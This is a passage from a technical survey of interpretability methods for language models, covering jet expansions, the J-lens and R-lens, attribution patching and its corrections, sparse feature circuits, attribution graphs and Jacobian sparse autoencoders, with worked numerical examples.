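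Whatever the paths leave out goes into a remainder, defined as the true output minus the sum of the paths. The total is therefore exact even when the paths describe the model poorly. Higher-order jets don't necessarily help, because a Taylor polynomial can be inaccurate far from its centre, and each centre is only one part of the actual input. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the method as a way to rewrite the computation, not as an approximation. In their experiments, they report, the remainder was often small and the paths' combined logits had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the model's. Any other expansion needs the same checks before its paths can be trusted to describe the model.

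### The logit lens and tables of word pairs

The logit lens is a special case of a jet expansion. Let D stand for the final normalisation and unembedding, h for an intermediate state, and h_final for the final state. A jet of order zero keeps only the first term of the polynomial, so the jet of D centred on h is D(h), whatever the value of h_final. This is the logit lens, and the remainder contains everything the later layers add.

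Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, an earlier version of the work, use this to define new lenses. One of them replaces the order-zero jet with a higher-order one. At first order, that gives

D(h) + D′(h)(h_final − h),

where D′(h) is the Jacobian of D at h. This is closer to the model's output, but it also uses the final state. If there were no normalisation, D would be linear and the formula would give the model's exact output at every layer, without revealing anything about the state at that layer. A second new lens uses the output of each block as a separate centre, to bring out what each block contributes.

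Researchers can also use jets to study a model without giving it any text. A path that starts from a single token and ends in the logits is a function of that token alone, so they can evaluate it for every token in the vocabulary. This gives a table of word pairs, each scored by how strongly the path promotes the second word after the first. Longer paths give similar tables for groups of three or more words.

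In one case study, Chen and colleagues use these tables to measure how much toxic language a model has learned. They conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards answers people prefer, reduces toxic knowledge but does not eliminate it. In another, they follow the open model OLMo through pretraining and find that the word pair "at least" strengthens and then weakens.

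An ordinary toxicity test depends on which prompts the researchers choose, whereas a table of word pairs covers every possible first word. However, each table describes only some of the paths, and other paths may cancel their effect in a real text. A high score for a toxic pair is therefore evidence that the association remains in the weights, but the model may never write that pair.

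## A corrected backward pass and the dispute over early layers

Holding some factors constant in the backward pass makes a linear map exact for one prompt. This can also change what an averaged lens shows, and it seems to help most in the early layers, where the J-lens works worst. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that J-lens readouts are noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that coherent content emerges in the model only after an initial band of layers. But the early states might contain concepts that the averaged Jacobian does not recover.

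The J-lens may be unreliable at early layers. To reach layer 4 of a 64-layer model, the backward pass goes through about 60 layers. Each layer's derivative describes its response to a small change, which can differ from its response to a whole concept, and these differences compound across layers. Ostrow and colleagues also find that the J-lens favours directions along which small changes grow from layer to layer. A concept that one early layer writes and another soon uses and erases may not lie along such a direction.

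The R-lens, which appeared in August 2026, is a J-lens with a modified backward pass. Its developers wanted to test whether limiting these errors would make the early layers readable.

### Three rules for the backward pass

The modification comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method for explaining a network's output. LRP divides the output score among the inputs to the last step, then divides each share among the inputs to the step before, and continues down to the layer of interest. Its rules aim to keep the total constant along the way. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar (2025), in *RelP*, used LRP coefficients in place of derivatives to estimate the effects of activation patching. The R-lens uses three of their rules:

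| Step | Ordinary derivative | R-lens |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, x/r | Includes the change in the divisor r | Treats r as constant |
| Activation function, x·sigmoid(x) | sigmoid(x) + x·sigmoid(x)·(1 − sigmoid(x)) | sigmoid(x) |
| Product of two branches, ab | b for a, and a for b | b/2 for a, and a/2 for b |

The first rule matters most for a concept that makes up a large part of the state. For the state (3, 4) in the previous section, the ordinary derivative of the normalisation step along the state's own direction is zero. With the divisor held constant, a push of length 1 in that direction gives a response of length 0.28. The ordinary derivative can therefore miss a concept just because the concept dominates the state.

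The second rule can change the sign of an effect. At x = −2, the activation function has the value −0.238 and a slope of −0.091, so a small increase in x lowers the output further. But increasing x to 0 raises the output to 0. In place of the slope, the R-lens uses sigmoid(−2), or 0.119, which has the correct sign for the larger increase but not for the small one.

The third rule prevents double counting. The example neuron multiplies 1.762 from "Nobel" by 3 from "Peace" to get 5.28. Multiplying each factor by the ordinary derivative with respect to it gives 5.28 both times, which adds up to twice the neuron's value. The half-rule gives each branch 2.64, whereas Golden's detached Jacobian gives one branch the full 5.28.

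As a side effect, the half-rule reduces the weight of long routes. A route through ten MLPs counts for only 1/1,024 of what it otherwise would, while the direct route through the residual stream keeps its full weight. Because the mismatches described above compound along long routes, this down-weighting could explain much of the improvement. Fitting a lens with the half-rule alone would show how much.

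The rules leave the linear layers unchanged because the basic LRP rule for them already gives the ordinary derivative. They also leave attention unchanged, including the normalisation of the query and key vectors. Golden holds the attention weights constant, but the R-lens lets them vary, so the R-lens matrices would not reproduce the model's output exactly even on a single prompt.

### Models with many experts

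In some large models, called mixtures of experts, each layer has many MLPs (the experts) and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. Some of these models also have a shared expert that processes every token. The R-lens applies the three rules inside all the experts and holds the router's weights fixed. It also multiplies the gradient through the shared expert by a constant, which gives this expert more influence on the lens.

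The developers chose the constant by trying several values. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the chosen lenses for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B both use 4. This departs from the aim of keeping the total constant, since the shared expert now passes back four times its normal share. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also carries several parallel streams between layers instead of a single vector, and the developers hold constant the coefficients that mix them. The published lens for the third mixture model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, uses only the three basic rules.

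These changes affect only the gradients. The developers fitted a J-lens and an R-lens for each of eight models on the same texts, so comparing them is a fair test of the backward pass, apart from the tuning of the constant.

### Earlier readouts

Some concepts appeared many layers earlier with the R-lens, and others appeared only there:

| Token | Concept | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | Japan | From layer 2 | From layer 14 |
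| "Jordan", after "Michael" | basketball | From layer 4 | From layer 20 |
| "aganst" | against | First at layer 4 | Never at this token |
| "Verona" | Italy | First around layer 5 | Below rank 1,000 |

In a passage that briefly mentions Albert Einstein, "physicists" was among the R-lens's top ten tokens at around layers 6 to 17 but never among the J-lens's. But most concepts that the R-lens shows early also appear in the J-lens at later layers, so the R-lens is more useful for finding out when a concept appears than whether it appears.

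The early R-lens readouts also contained far fewer fragments and unrelated words. Many of the remaining tokens were clearly related to the text, such as "fifth" at the word "fourth". During a two-step question, a Chinese phrase meaning "what is this?" appeared as early as layer 6. This phrase may be meaningful, even though it looks like noise. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda reports preliminary evidence that a similar phrase, "what does this mean", plays a causal role when Qwen 3.6 27B processes ambiguous sentences. Counts of meaningless tokens therefore depend on what the researchers recognise as meaningful.

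For a more systematic test, the developers used five sets of prompts: two-step facts, multilingual questions, associations, typos and rhyming couplets. One association prompt describes a woman who can't buy groceries without strangers pointing at her and holding up their phones, and the unnamed concept is fame. For the factual and multilingual sets, the developers kept only the questions the model answered correctly. They measured pass@10 at each layer, then averaged over layers and categories.

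This average rewards early recovery much more than Anthropic's method, which scores each lens at its best layer. In a 60-layer model, a lens that shows "Japan" from layer 2 to the end would succeed at 97 per cent of layers, and one that shows it from layer 14 would succeed at 77 per cent.

The R-lens did better than the J-lens, both over the first half of the layers and over all of them, on every model except the smallest dense model and the smallest mixture of experts. Its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them per token.

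If the R-lens's lead came only from errors building up with every layer, it should depend on the number of layers rather than the number of parameters. But Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B both have 32 layers, and only the larger one benefited. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 43 layers, fewer than the 64 in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. It is also one of two models for which the developers picked the best of several R-lens versions without doing the same for the J-lens. If they picked it using the prompts in the final comparison, the result overstates the R-lens's lead. The same procedure gave the R-lens no advantage on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so picking the best version doesn't guarantee a gain.

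The small number of texts may also favour the R-lens. The developers fitted every lens on only 25 texts, and *DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts* gives a maximum length of 128 tokens for that model, a small sample compared with Anthropic's 1,000 sequences. Gurnee and colleagues gained little from using more than 10 texts, but they scored each lens at its best layer, so their result is weak evidence about the first third of the network. If ordinary Jacobians vary more between texts than the modified ones, a small sample puts the J-lens at a disadvantage. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports high similarity between J-lenses fitted on different sets of 25 texts, but the residual stream inflates that similarity, so the result doesn't rule this out. Repeating the comparison with a J-lens fitted on 1,000 texts would show whether the small sample favours the R-lens.

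### Removing the directions

The developers also tested whether the model uses the R-lens directions. For each of 30 two-step questions, they removed the direction for the intermediate answer from the hidden state at the prompt's second-to-last token, using each lens's direction in turn. They sampled eight answers to each question before and after the removal, and a small language model graded them.

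On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. This was true for removal from all layers and, except in the two smaller mixture-of-experts models, for removal from only the first half of the layers. The difference was especially large for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

This is good evidence that the R-lens picks out directions that matter for the answer, though removing a direction that accounts for more of the state's length would also do more damage. Removing a random direction that accounts for just as much of the length would be a useful control. The test provides less evidence about the earliest layers, because the first half of the network includes part of the range where the J-lens already works. It also edits the second-to-last token of the prompt, so it doesn't test whether the model uses the "Japan" that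 appears at "sushi" in layer 2.

The R-lens might be expected to do well in this test because its matrix averages relevance coefficients, which are not true derivatives of the model's output. For the activation function, the coefficient equals Golden's detached slope, which is less accurate than the derivative for small changes but exact when the input drops to zero. It is therefore well suited to estimating the effect of removing something. Because the coefficients are not derivatives, the R-lens can't be described as an average first-order effect on the output, as the J-lens can, and it also lacks the J-lens's link to linear regression.

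Relevance also depends on how a programmer writes the computation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues) proves this for the rules that the AttnLRP method uses for products, and confirms it in experiments on linear attention layers. The half-rule has the same weakness. Suppose a network multiplies three numbers, x, y and z. If it computes (xy)z, the half-rule gives z half of the result and x and y a quarter each. If it computes x(yz), x gets half. The output and the ordinary derivatives are the same in both cases. An R-lens direction therefore needs support from interventions more than a J-lens direction does.

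### Tests by other researchers

Results from other groups are mixed. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, compares the two lenses on a score for detecting uncertainty. The R-lens developers had fitted both lenses on the same data. The two lenses' scores rose and fell together across the layers, and the R-lens did no better in early layers, so it doesn't improve every kind of early readout. This is consistent with the results on "Japan" and "basketball", since a model may retrieve facts about a name long before it computes how uncertain its answer is.

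Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, adopt the modified backward pass in Anthropic's own successor to the J-lens, the J++ lens. They report that some positions in a text contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt an average that weights all positions equally. The J++ lens is the variant mentioned earlier that averages the Jacobian separately for eight clusters of hidden states. It combines the eight averages into one matrix:

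J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈.

Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that the weights w come from questions with a known intermediate, such as "heart" when the question asks how many chambers are in the organ that pumps blood. Clusters with incoherent readouts get small or negative weights. A final filter removes tokens that keep appearing without good reason. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the J++ lens found intermediates more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

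Unlike the J-lens, the J++ lens has a training target. Its eight weights per layer leave much less room for fitting the answer than a tuned lens's full matrix, but training still selects for readable intermediates. An intermediate that appears early in a J++ readout is therefore more convincing if the researchers didn't use that kind of question to choose the weights.

Petrowitsch and colleagues used the J++ lens on Qwen3.5-4B to decode what fine-tuning had changed in the weights. The ordinary J-lens raised the same unrelated tokens at many layers, but the J++ lens did not. The R-lens developers found that the new backward pass gave no advantage on this model, the smallest they tested, so the clusters and their weights may explain most of the J++ lens's improvement. However, the R-lens developers used different tasks, and the J-lens used 300 passages while the J++ lens used 64.

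### Stored knowledge or a step of reasoning

The R-lens developers conclude that the early layers do contain concepts the model could put into words. Their examples support this, and "basketball" at "Jordan" would be hard to explain as an accident of the backward pass. The stronger claim, that the model is already reasoning with these concepts, needs more evidence, because a model could retrieve "Japan" at "sushi", "Italy" at "Verona" and "against" at "aganst" from the word alone, whatever the question is.

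The developers also used linear probes, simple classifiers that take a hidden state as input, to estimate how early a lens could find a concept. For a question about an athlete, for example, they trained a probe to tell ten famous athletes apart and found the earliest layer at which it was at least 99 per cent accurate. The R-lens showed the relevant concepts closer to this layer than the J-lens did, and for landmarks it showed them even earlier.

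The last result means the probes don't set a true limit, and the developers call the bound crude. A probe can also distinguish Michael Jordan from another athlete by his name alone. High accuracy at an early layer therefore shows that the state identifies the person, but not that the model has retrieved his sport.

Arithmetic would be a better test of reasoning, because no single token in "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7" has a stored association with 21. Anthropic's six prompt sets include one on the order of operations, but the five R-lens sets do not. In Opus 4.5, patching the residual stream without a lens showed that the model uses 21 at about 71 per cent depth, far beyond the disputed layers. Factual questions may work differently, so they need a separate test.

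One could give the model a fact that conflicts with what it has learned: "In this story, sushi comes from Peru. The capital of the country that sushi comes from is". If the R-lens showed "Japan" at the second "sushi" in the early layers and "Peru" only later, the early readout would reflect stored knowledge, because the correct answer depends on Peru. If it showed "Peru" early, the model would already have brought in information from the previous sentence.

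The researchers could test whether the early layers use that information by swapping Peru for Chile in the first third of the network, then restoring the original Peru and Chile coordinates at every position before the later layers run. Without the restoration, the swapped country would stay in the residual stream, and a later layer could use it. If the model still answered "Santiago" after the restoration, the early layers must have used the country to compute something else. If it answered "Lima", the country was readable in the early layers, but the model had probably not yet used it to work out the answer.

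On Qwen3.6-27B, the similarity between layers also shows only two or three bands with the R-lens, compared with four or five with the J-lens, so some of the divisions in the J-lens chart may come from the lens itself. But Anthropic's experiment with mixtures of two country names measured hidden states directly, and still found that they changed from blends to a clear choice of one country mostly between 21 and 42 per cent depth. So the model can have readable words in its early layers and still change how it handles concepts about a third of the way through.

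## Attribution from one component or feature to another

Even an accurate readout doesn't show how much a particular attention head or neuron contributed to the model's answer. Activation patching measures this directly, but it needs a separate run for every component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons to test in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on one 1,024-token prompt, treating each neuron at each token position as a separate component. Neel Nanda's attribution patching avoids most of these runs by estimating all the effects from a single gradient.

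### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Take the earlier prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre, and let L be the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". One component has the activation a_clean on the Colosseum prompt and a_other on the Louvre prompt. Patching a_other into the Colosseum run changes L by

L(a_other) − L(a_clean).

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of this difference:

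effect ≈ (a_other − a_clean) · ∂L/∂a,

with the gradient taken on the Colosseum run. A backward pass that starts from L gives this gradient for every component at once, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate all 2.7 billion effects. For a state in the residual stream, the gradient is the prompt's own Jacobian combined with the gradient of L at the final layer. Nothing averages away the effects specific to this prompt, which are what a researcher wants to know about here.

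Researchers then run activation patching on the components with the largest estimates. This catches overestimates, but components whose estimates are much too low never get tested. Kramár and colleagues therefore focus on these false negatives.

The same formula can attribute an output to the words of the prompt. If a token's embedding is replaced with the zero vector, the estimated effect is minus the embedding times the gradient. Without the minus sign, this is a long-standing method called gradient × input. Ferrando and colleagues also describe a contrastive version, which uses the difference between two words' scores to explain choices such as why a model wrote "has" rather than "have". The attributions from gradient × input don't generally add up to the output, but the contributions from Golden's detached Jacobian do.

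### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

When an attention head divides its attention between two positions, the weight on one of them is sigmoid(s), where s is the difference between their scores. Suppose this head adds 10 × sigmoid(s) to L, and that s is 5 on the clean prompt and −1 on the other prompt. The weight falls from 0.993 to 0.269, so the true effect of the patch is −7.24. Attribution patching estimates an effect of only −0.40, because the sigmoid is almost flat at s = 5, with a slope of 0.0066.

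Kramár and colleagues correct this by calculating the new attention weight exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it. In the example this gives the right answer, −7.24. Correcting all the heads in a model takes less computation than two forward passes.

A gradient estimate can also miss a component that affects the output through two routes whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises L by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimate is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, which is ten times too small.

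To find such components, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. They then add up the absolute values of the estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one. If the neuron is in a ten-layer model, blocking the later layer gives an estimate of 5, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and the other eight passes give 0.05 each. The result is 5.4 / 9 = 0.6. This is close to 0.5 only by chance, but the neuron now ranks high enough for someone to patch it.

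Of the three worst-ranked neurons that this procedure recovered in Pythia-12B, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so that explanation does not apply to it. Perhaps two of its indirect routes cancelled each other.

Kramár and colleagues call the method with both corrections AtP∗. On a Pythia-12B prompt that asks for a city's country, the attention correction accounted for most of the improvement in ranking attention components. Blocking layers helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. Even without corrections, attribution patching found the most important components with less total compute than the alternatives, such as patching random groups of components.

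### Using more than one gradient

Integrated gradients is an older method that evaluates the gradient at several points between a_clean and a_other and uses the average:

effect = (a_other − a_clean) · (average of ∂L/∂a along the straight line).

With enough points, the result is exact for a single component, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. Using one gradient from halfway along the path takes less compute. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that, under a symmetry condition, the gradient at the starting point has about twice the error of the gradient at the midpoint.

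Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead add the next term of the Taylor expansion. With δ = a_other − a_clean and H for the matrix of second derivatives of L, the estimate becomes

effect ≈ δ · ∂L/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ.

For the attention head above, the methods give:

| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.40 |
| With the second-order term | −1.58 |
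| One gradient at the midpoint | −6.30 |
| Integrated gradients, three points | −7.45 |
| AtP∗ | −7.24 |
| True effect | −7.24 |

The second-order term barely helps in this example because the sigmoid's curvature at s = 5 is also a poor guide to its shape further away. Splitting the patch into several steps and correcting each one avoids this problem.

Zhang and Wang find that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This is consistent with the finding about saturated attention, because that finding concerns queries and keys, which feed directly into a softmax.

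They tested their correction on predicting a name, as in "Michael and Jessica went to the bar. Michael gave a drink to", and on recalling facts. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
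|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Too costly |

Several steps nearly eliminate the error on names in GPT-2 and Llama, but every method still has a large error on facts. In the factual prompts, the researchers replaced one token with a random one, which may change the activations too much for any of these corrections to work.

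The amount of computation is also a problem. Zhang and Wang count one forward pass and two backward passes to correct one head in one step. Activation patching gives that head's exact effect in a single forward pass, so patching would take less computation for a few suspicious heads. Integrated gradients has the same drawback if each component gets its own path. Moving all the components together lets them share gradients, but then each estimate also reflects changes in the other components.

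*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) instead uses the available computing time for exact patches. Many of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign, so the method patches a sample of components and adds their median error to the estimates for the others. With 256 exact patches per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same running time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. The correction adds the same number to every remaining estimate, which leaves their order unchanged, so it improves the sizes of the effects more than the ranking.

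Errors also recur across prompts. On factual questions, correcting each head's estimated effect by its average error on earlier prompts reduced the error in its average effect by 75 to 79 per cent. This correction needs no exact patches on the new prompts, but a researcher has to collect calibration data for each task.

### How well the estimates match real patches

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use the relevance coefficients behind the R-lens in place of the gradient in attribution patching. Their method, relevance patching or RelP, needs the same number of passes as attribution patching. They compared both with activation patching on 100 prompts of the name-prediction kind, where the replacement prompt swaps the two names. Each cell gives the correlation for attribution patching, then for RelP:

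| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP matches activation patching much better than attribution patching does for the residual stream, and usually for MLP outputs. It makes less difference for attention outputs, where attribution patching often works well already. RelP also uses the ordinary derivative of the attention weights here, so it would give the same −0.40 for the saturated head. Both methods do much worse on Qwen2-7B, the largest model. All these figures come from one sentence pattern, so they don't show how RelP performs on facts or arithmetic.

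A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the estimates are the right size. If every estimate were twice the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found this kind of bias when they scored the connections between components. Their estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the true effects, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, so the estimates were typically almost twice the true effect.

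Attribution patching can also fail for an entire model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tests it on π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. The correlation between its estimates and the activation patching results was 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. Attribution patching predicted that changing the direction in an instruction would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the true effect was negative. Researchers using a new architecture therefore need to check some estimates with activation patching before trusting the rest.

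### Circuits made of features

The formula applies to any quantity that affects the output, including the features of a sparse autoencoder. Marks, Rager and colleagues used it to find sparse feature circuits. They estimated each feature's effect on the output, usually with integrated gradients, and kept the features whose effect was above a threshold.

To test a circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with average values and calculate its faithfulness:

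(score with the circuit only − score with nothing) / (score of the full model − score with nothing),

where "nothing" means that every component has its average value. If the three scores are 3.3 for the circuit, 4 for the full model and 0.5 for nothing, the faithfulness is 0.8. They also calculate the same ratio for everything except the circuit. A value close to zero means that the circuit left out little that matters.

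Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia-70M with sentences that require subject-verb agreement. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten points, using much less computation.

These circuits also include error nodes, which carry whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Removing the residual stream error nodes severely damaged performance, so the features alone did not contain everything the model needed. Removing the MLP and attention error nodes did less damage.

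### Attribution graphs

Sparse feature circuits leave the model's own MLPs in place, so the derivative between two features passes through many neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaces the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder is trained to produce an MLP's output from its input using sparse features. The paper uses a cross-layer transcoder, where each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

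For each prompt, they also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation divisors, as Golden does, so the path from one feature's output to another's input is linear. The strength of the connection, or edge, from source feature s to target feature t is

edge = a_s × (e_t · J d_s).

Here a_s is the activation of the source, and d_s is its decoder vector, the direction it writes to the residual stream. J is the Jacobian of the frozen path from the source to the target, and e_t is the target's encoder vector, the direction it reads. J leaves out routes through other features, which have their own edges. The output word's row of the unembedding replaces e_t when the edge goes to an output word.

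An attribution graph contains all these edges for one prompt. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* calculates the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on every other feature and on the output scores. The error nodes represent the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's. When they are included, each target's input exactly equals the sum of its incoming edges and a constant. However, an error node isn't broken down into features, so a graph explains little if error nodes supply most of the answer.

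### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could identify Texas first, or it could associate Dallas with Austin directly. The following example uses invented numbers to show how an attribution graph distinguishes the two routes.

The feature for Dallas has an activation of 4 and writes in the direction (1, 0). An attention head at the end of the prompt gives the "Dallas" position a weight of 0.5, and its fixed matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). J d_s is therefore (0, 0.5). The feature for Texas reads the direction (0, 2), so the edge from Dallas to Texas is 4 × 1 = 4. If the Texas feature has a constant of −1, its activation is 3. The remaining edges might look like this:

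| From | To | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | 4 |
| Texas | Score of "Austin" | 3 |
| Capital | Score of "Austin" | 2 |
| Dallas | Score of "Austin" | 0.5 |
| Error node | Score of "Austin" | 0.5 |

"Austin" gets a score of 6, half of it from Texas and only 0.5 through the direct association with Dallas.

A real graph has far too many edges to read, so researchers prune it. One way is to divide each edge's size by the total size of all the edges into the same target, which gives a table of shares A. Adding up the shares along every route gives

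A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

In the example, Texas supplies 50 per cent of the input to "Austin", and Dallas supplies all of the input to Texas. Dallas influences the answer by 8 per cent directly and 50 per cent through Texas, or 58 per cent in total. Pruning nodes by their direct edges alone could have removed Dallas from the graph. Even pruning by total influence can remove edges that matter, since hundreds of weak edges can matter together even if none does alone.

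The graph describes the replacement model, and a transcoder can match an MLP's output without computing it the same way. Researchers therefore check the graph by changing features in the original model. Turning off the Texas feature should lower "Austin" from 6 to 3. Suppose a California feature raises "Sacramento" by as much as the Texas feature raises "Austin", and the capital feature raises both cities equally. Replacing the Texas feature with the California feature should then give "Sacramento" a score of 5 and make it the answer. This test resembles the J-lens swaps on two-step prompts, except that the directions come from a trained dictionary and the graph predicts the size of the change.

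### What frozen attention hides

The weight of 0.5 on "Dallas" is an input to this graph. Suppose the prompt says that Alice lives in Dallas and Bob in Oakland, and asks for the capital of Alice's state. Choosing the right city is the hard part, and the model may do it by attending to "Dallas" instead of "Oakland". The graph would show the path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but not how the model chose Dallas.

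Freezing the attention weights matters more for some interventions than others. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that patching an entire state kept 90 per cent of its effect when the researchers froze these weights. But when they trained a direction to change the output, much of the effect outside the intended route came from changes in attention at the answer position.

The softmax helps explain the difference. If a position has a small attention weight α, its score has to rise by about log(1/α) before the weight becomes large, which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. A trained direction can produce such a change even where patching the whole state doesn't. A graph could therefore describe the model's normal run well but fail to predict the effect of strong steering.

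### Training features so that few of them connect

Even with interpretable features, a graph is hard to understand if every feature depends on thousands of others. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train features to have few connections from the start. They train one autoencoder on an MLP's input and another on its output, and calculate how each output feature changes with each input feature. These derivatives form a Jacobian between features, and the training loss penalises its size:

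loss = reconstruction errors + (λ/k²) × Σ |J_ij|.

Each autoencoder keeps only its k most active features per token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Penalising absolute values favours a few large connections over many small ones. Suppose the Jacobian from two input features to two output features has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), so its absolute values add up to 2. Rotating the input and output features can turn it into a matrix with rows (0.71, 0) and (0, −0.71). The MLP is the same, but the sum falls to about 1.41, and each output now depends on only one input.

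With 32,000 features on each side, the full Jacobian would have about a billion entries per token. Only the active features matter, so with k = 32 active on each side, there are 1,024 entries to compute. Farnik and colleagues also derived a formula that gives these entries with three matrix multiplications, without a backward pass for each row. On Pythia-70M, training a pair of autoencoders with the penalty took 72 minutes, slightly longer than training two ordinary autoencoders at 33 minutes each.

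On Pythia-410M, the new autoencoders had far fewer large connections than ordinary ones. At the best setting of λ, replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions did only slightly more harm than with ordinary autoencoders, and automated interpretability scores were similar. The connections were much sparser in the trained model than in a copy with random weights, and the penalty made a bigger difference in the trained model. The sparsity therefore reflects something the model learned, not only the penalty.

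To check whether the derivatives also predict the effects of larger changes, the researchers reduced the activation of an input feature by 1, when a typical activation was 2.5. In 97.7 per cent of 10 million pairs of input and output features, the derivative very closely predicted the size of the change in the output feature. However, many of these pairs may have had almost no connection, which would make the prediction easy. The researchers also changed only one feature at a time, so the test doesn't show what happens when several change together.

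A Jacobian sparse autoencoder currently covers a single MLP layer and no attention, using features chosen to make that layer's computation simple. An attribution graph uses ordinary sparse features but covers a whole prompt. Farnik and colleagues implemented the Jacobian method for the simpler MLPs of GPT-2 and Pythia, and they expect it to extend fairly easily to the gated MLPs in most recent models.

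### Choosing between a lens and attribution

Researchers sometimes use a lens to score causes, by applying the unembedding to one component's output and reading off the answer's score. This measures only the direct contribution. In the Dallas graph, the Dallas feature contributes 0.5 directly to the score of "Austin", but turning it off would also turn off the Texas feature, and the score would fall by 3.5. The lens misses the effect that passes through the later nonlinear step. A gradient includes that step but predicts a drop of 4.5, because the calculation allows the Texas feature to fall below zero.

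*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) uses direct contributions to find heads that retrieve answers from a long text. For example, a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" in a sentence about where Yuki lives and write the direction for "Yuki". Ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads of Qwen3-8B reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to 0, while ablating heads chosen by the best earlier method reduced it only to 0.292.

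Yet only two of the top ten heads were also in the top ten from activation patching, and in Gemma-3-12B only three were. Backup heads may explain part of the disagreement. Gema and colleagues conclude that the selected heads matter as a group, but not necessarily individually. They also acknowledge that direct contributions may favour late layers, where fewer nonlinear steps remain. In these two models, however, most of the top heads from activation patching were also in the upper layers.

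The table compares the J-lens with the two main forms of attribution:

| | J-lens | Attribution patching | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds | Concepts in a state | Components that affect the output | Features that affect one another and the output |
| Derivative | Averaged over many texts | One prompt | One prompt, with parts frozen |
| Needs a second prompt | No | Yes | No |
| Needs a trained dictionary | No, but concepts must be vocabulary tokens | No, unless it scores features | Yes |
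| Attention weights | Free to change | Free to change, but estimates fail when saturated | Frozen, so the graph omits why a head attends where it does |
| Main cost | Thousands of backward passes per text, once per model | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt | Training the transcoders, then a backward pass per target on each prompt |

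## Replications, failures and use as a detector

Most of the evidence for the J-lens comes from Claude, whose weights Anthropic does not publish, so other researchers can check the method only by fitting their own lenses to open models. Their results range from close agreement to complete failure. The clearest failure is on GPT-2, the model family on which nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens.

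### The failure on GPT-2

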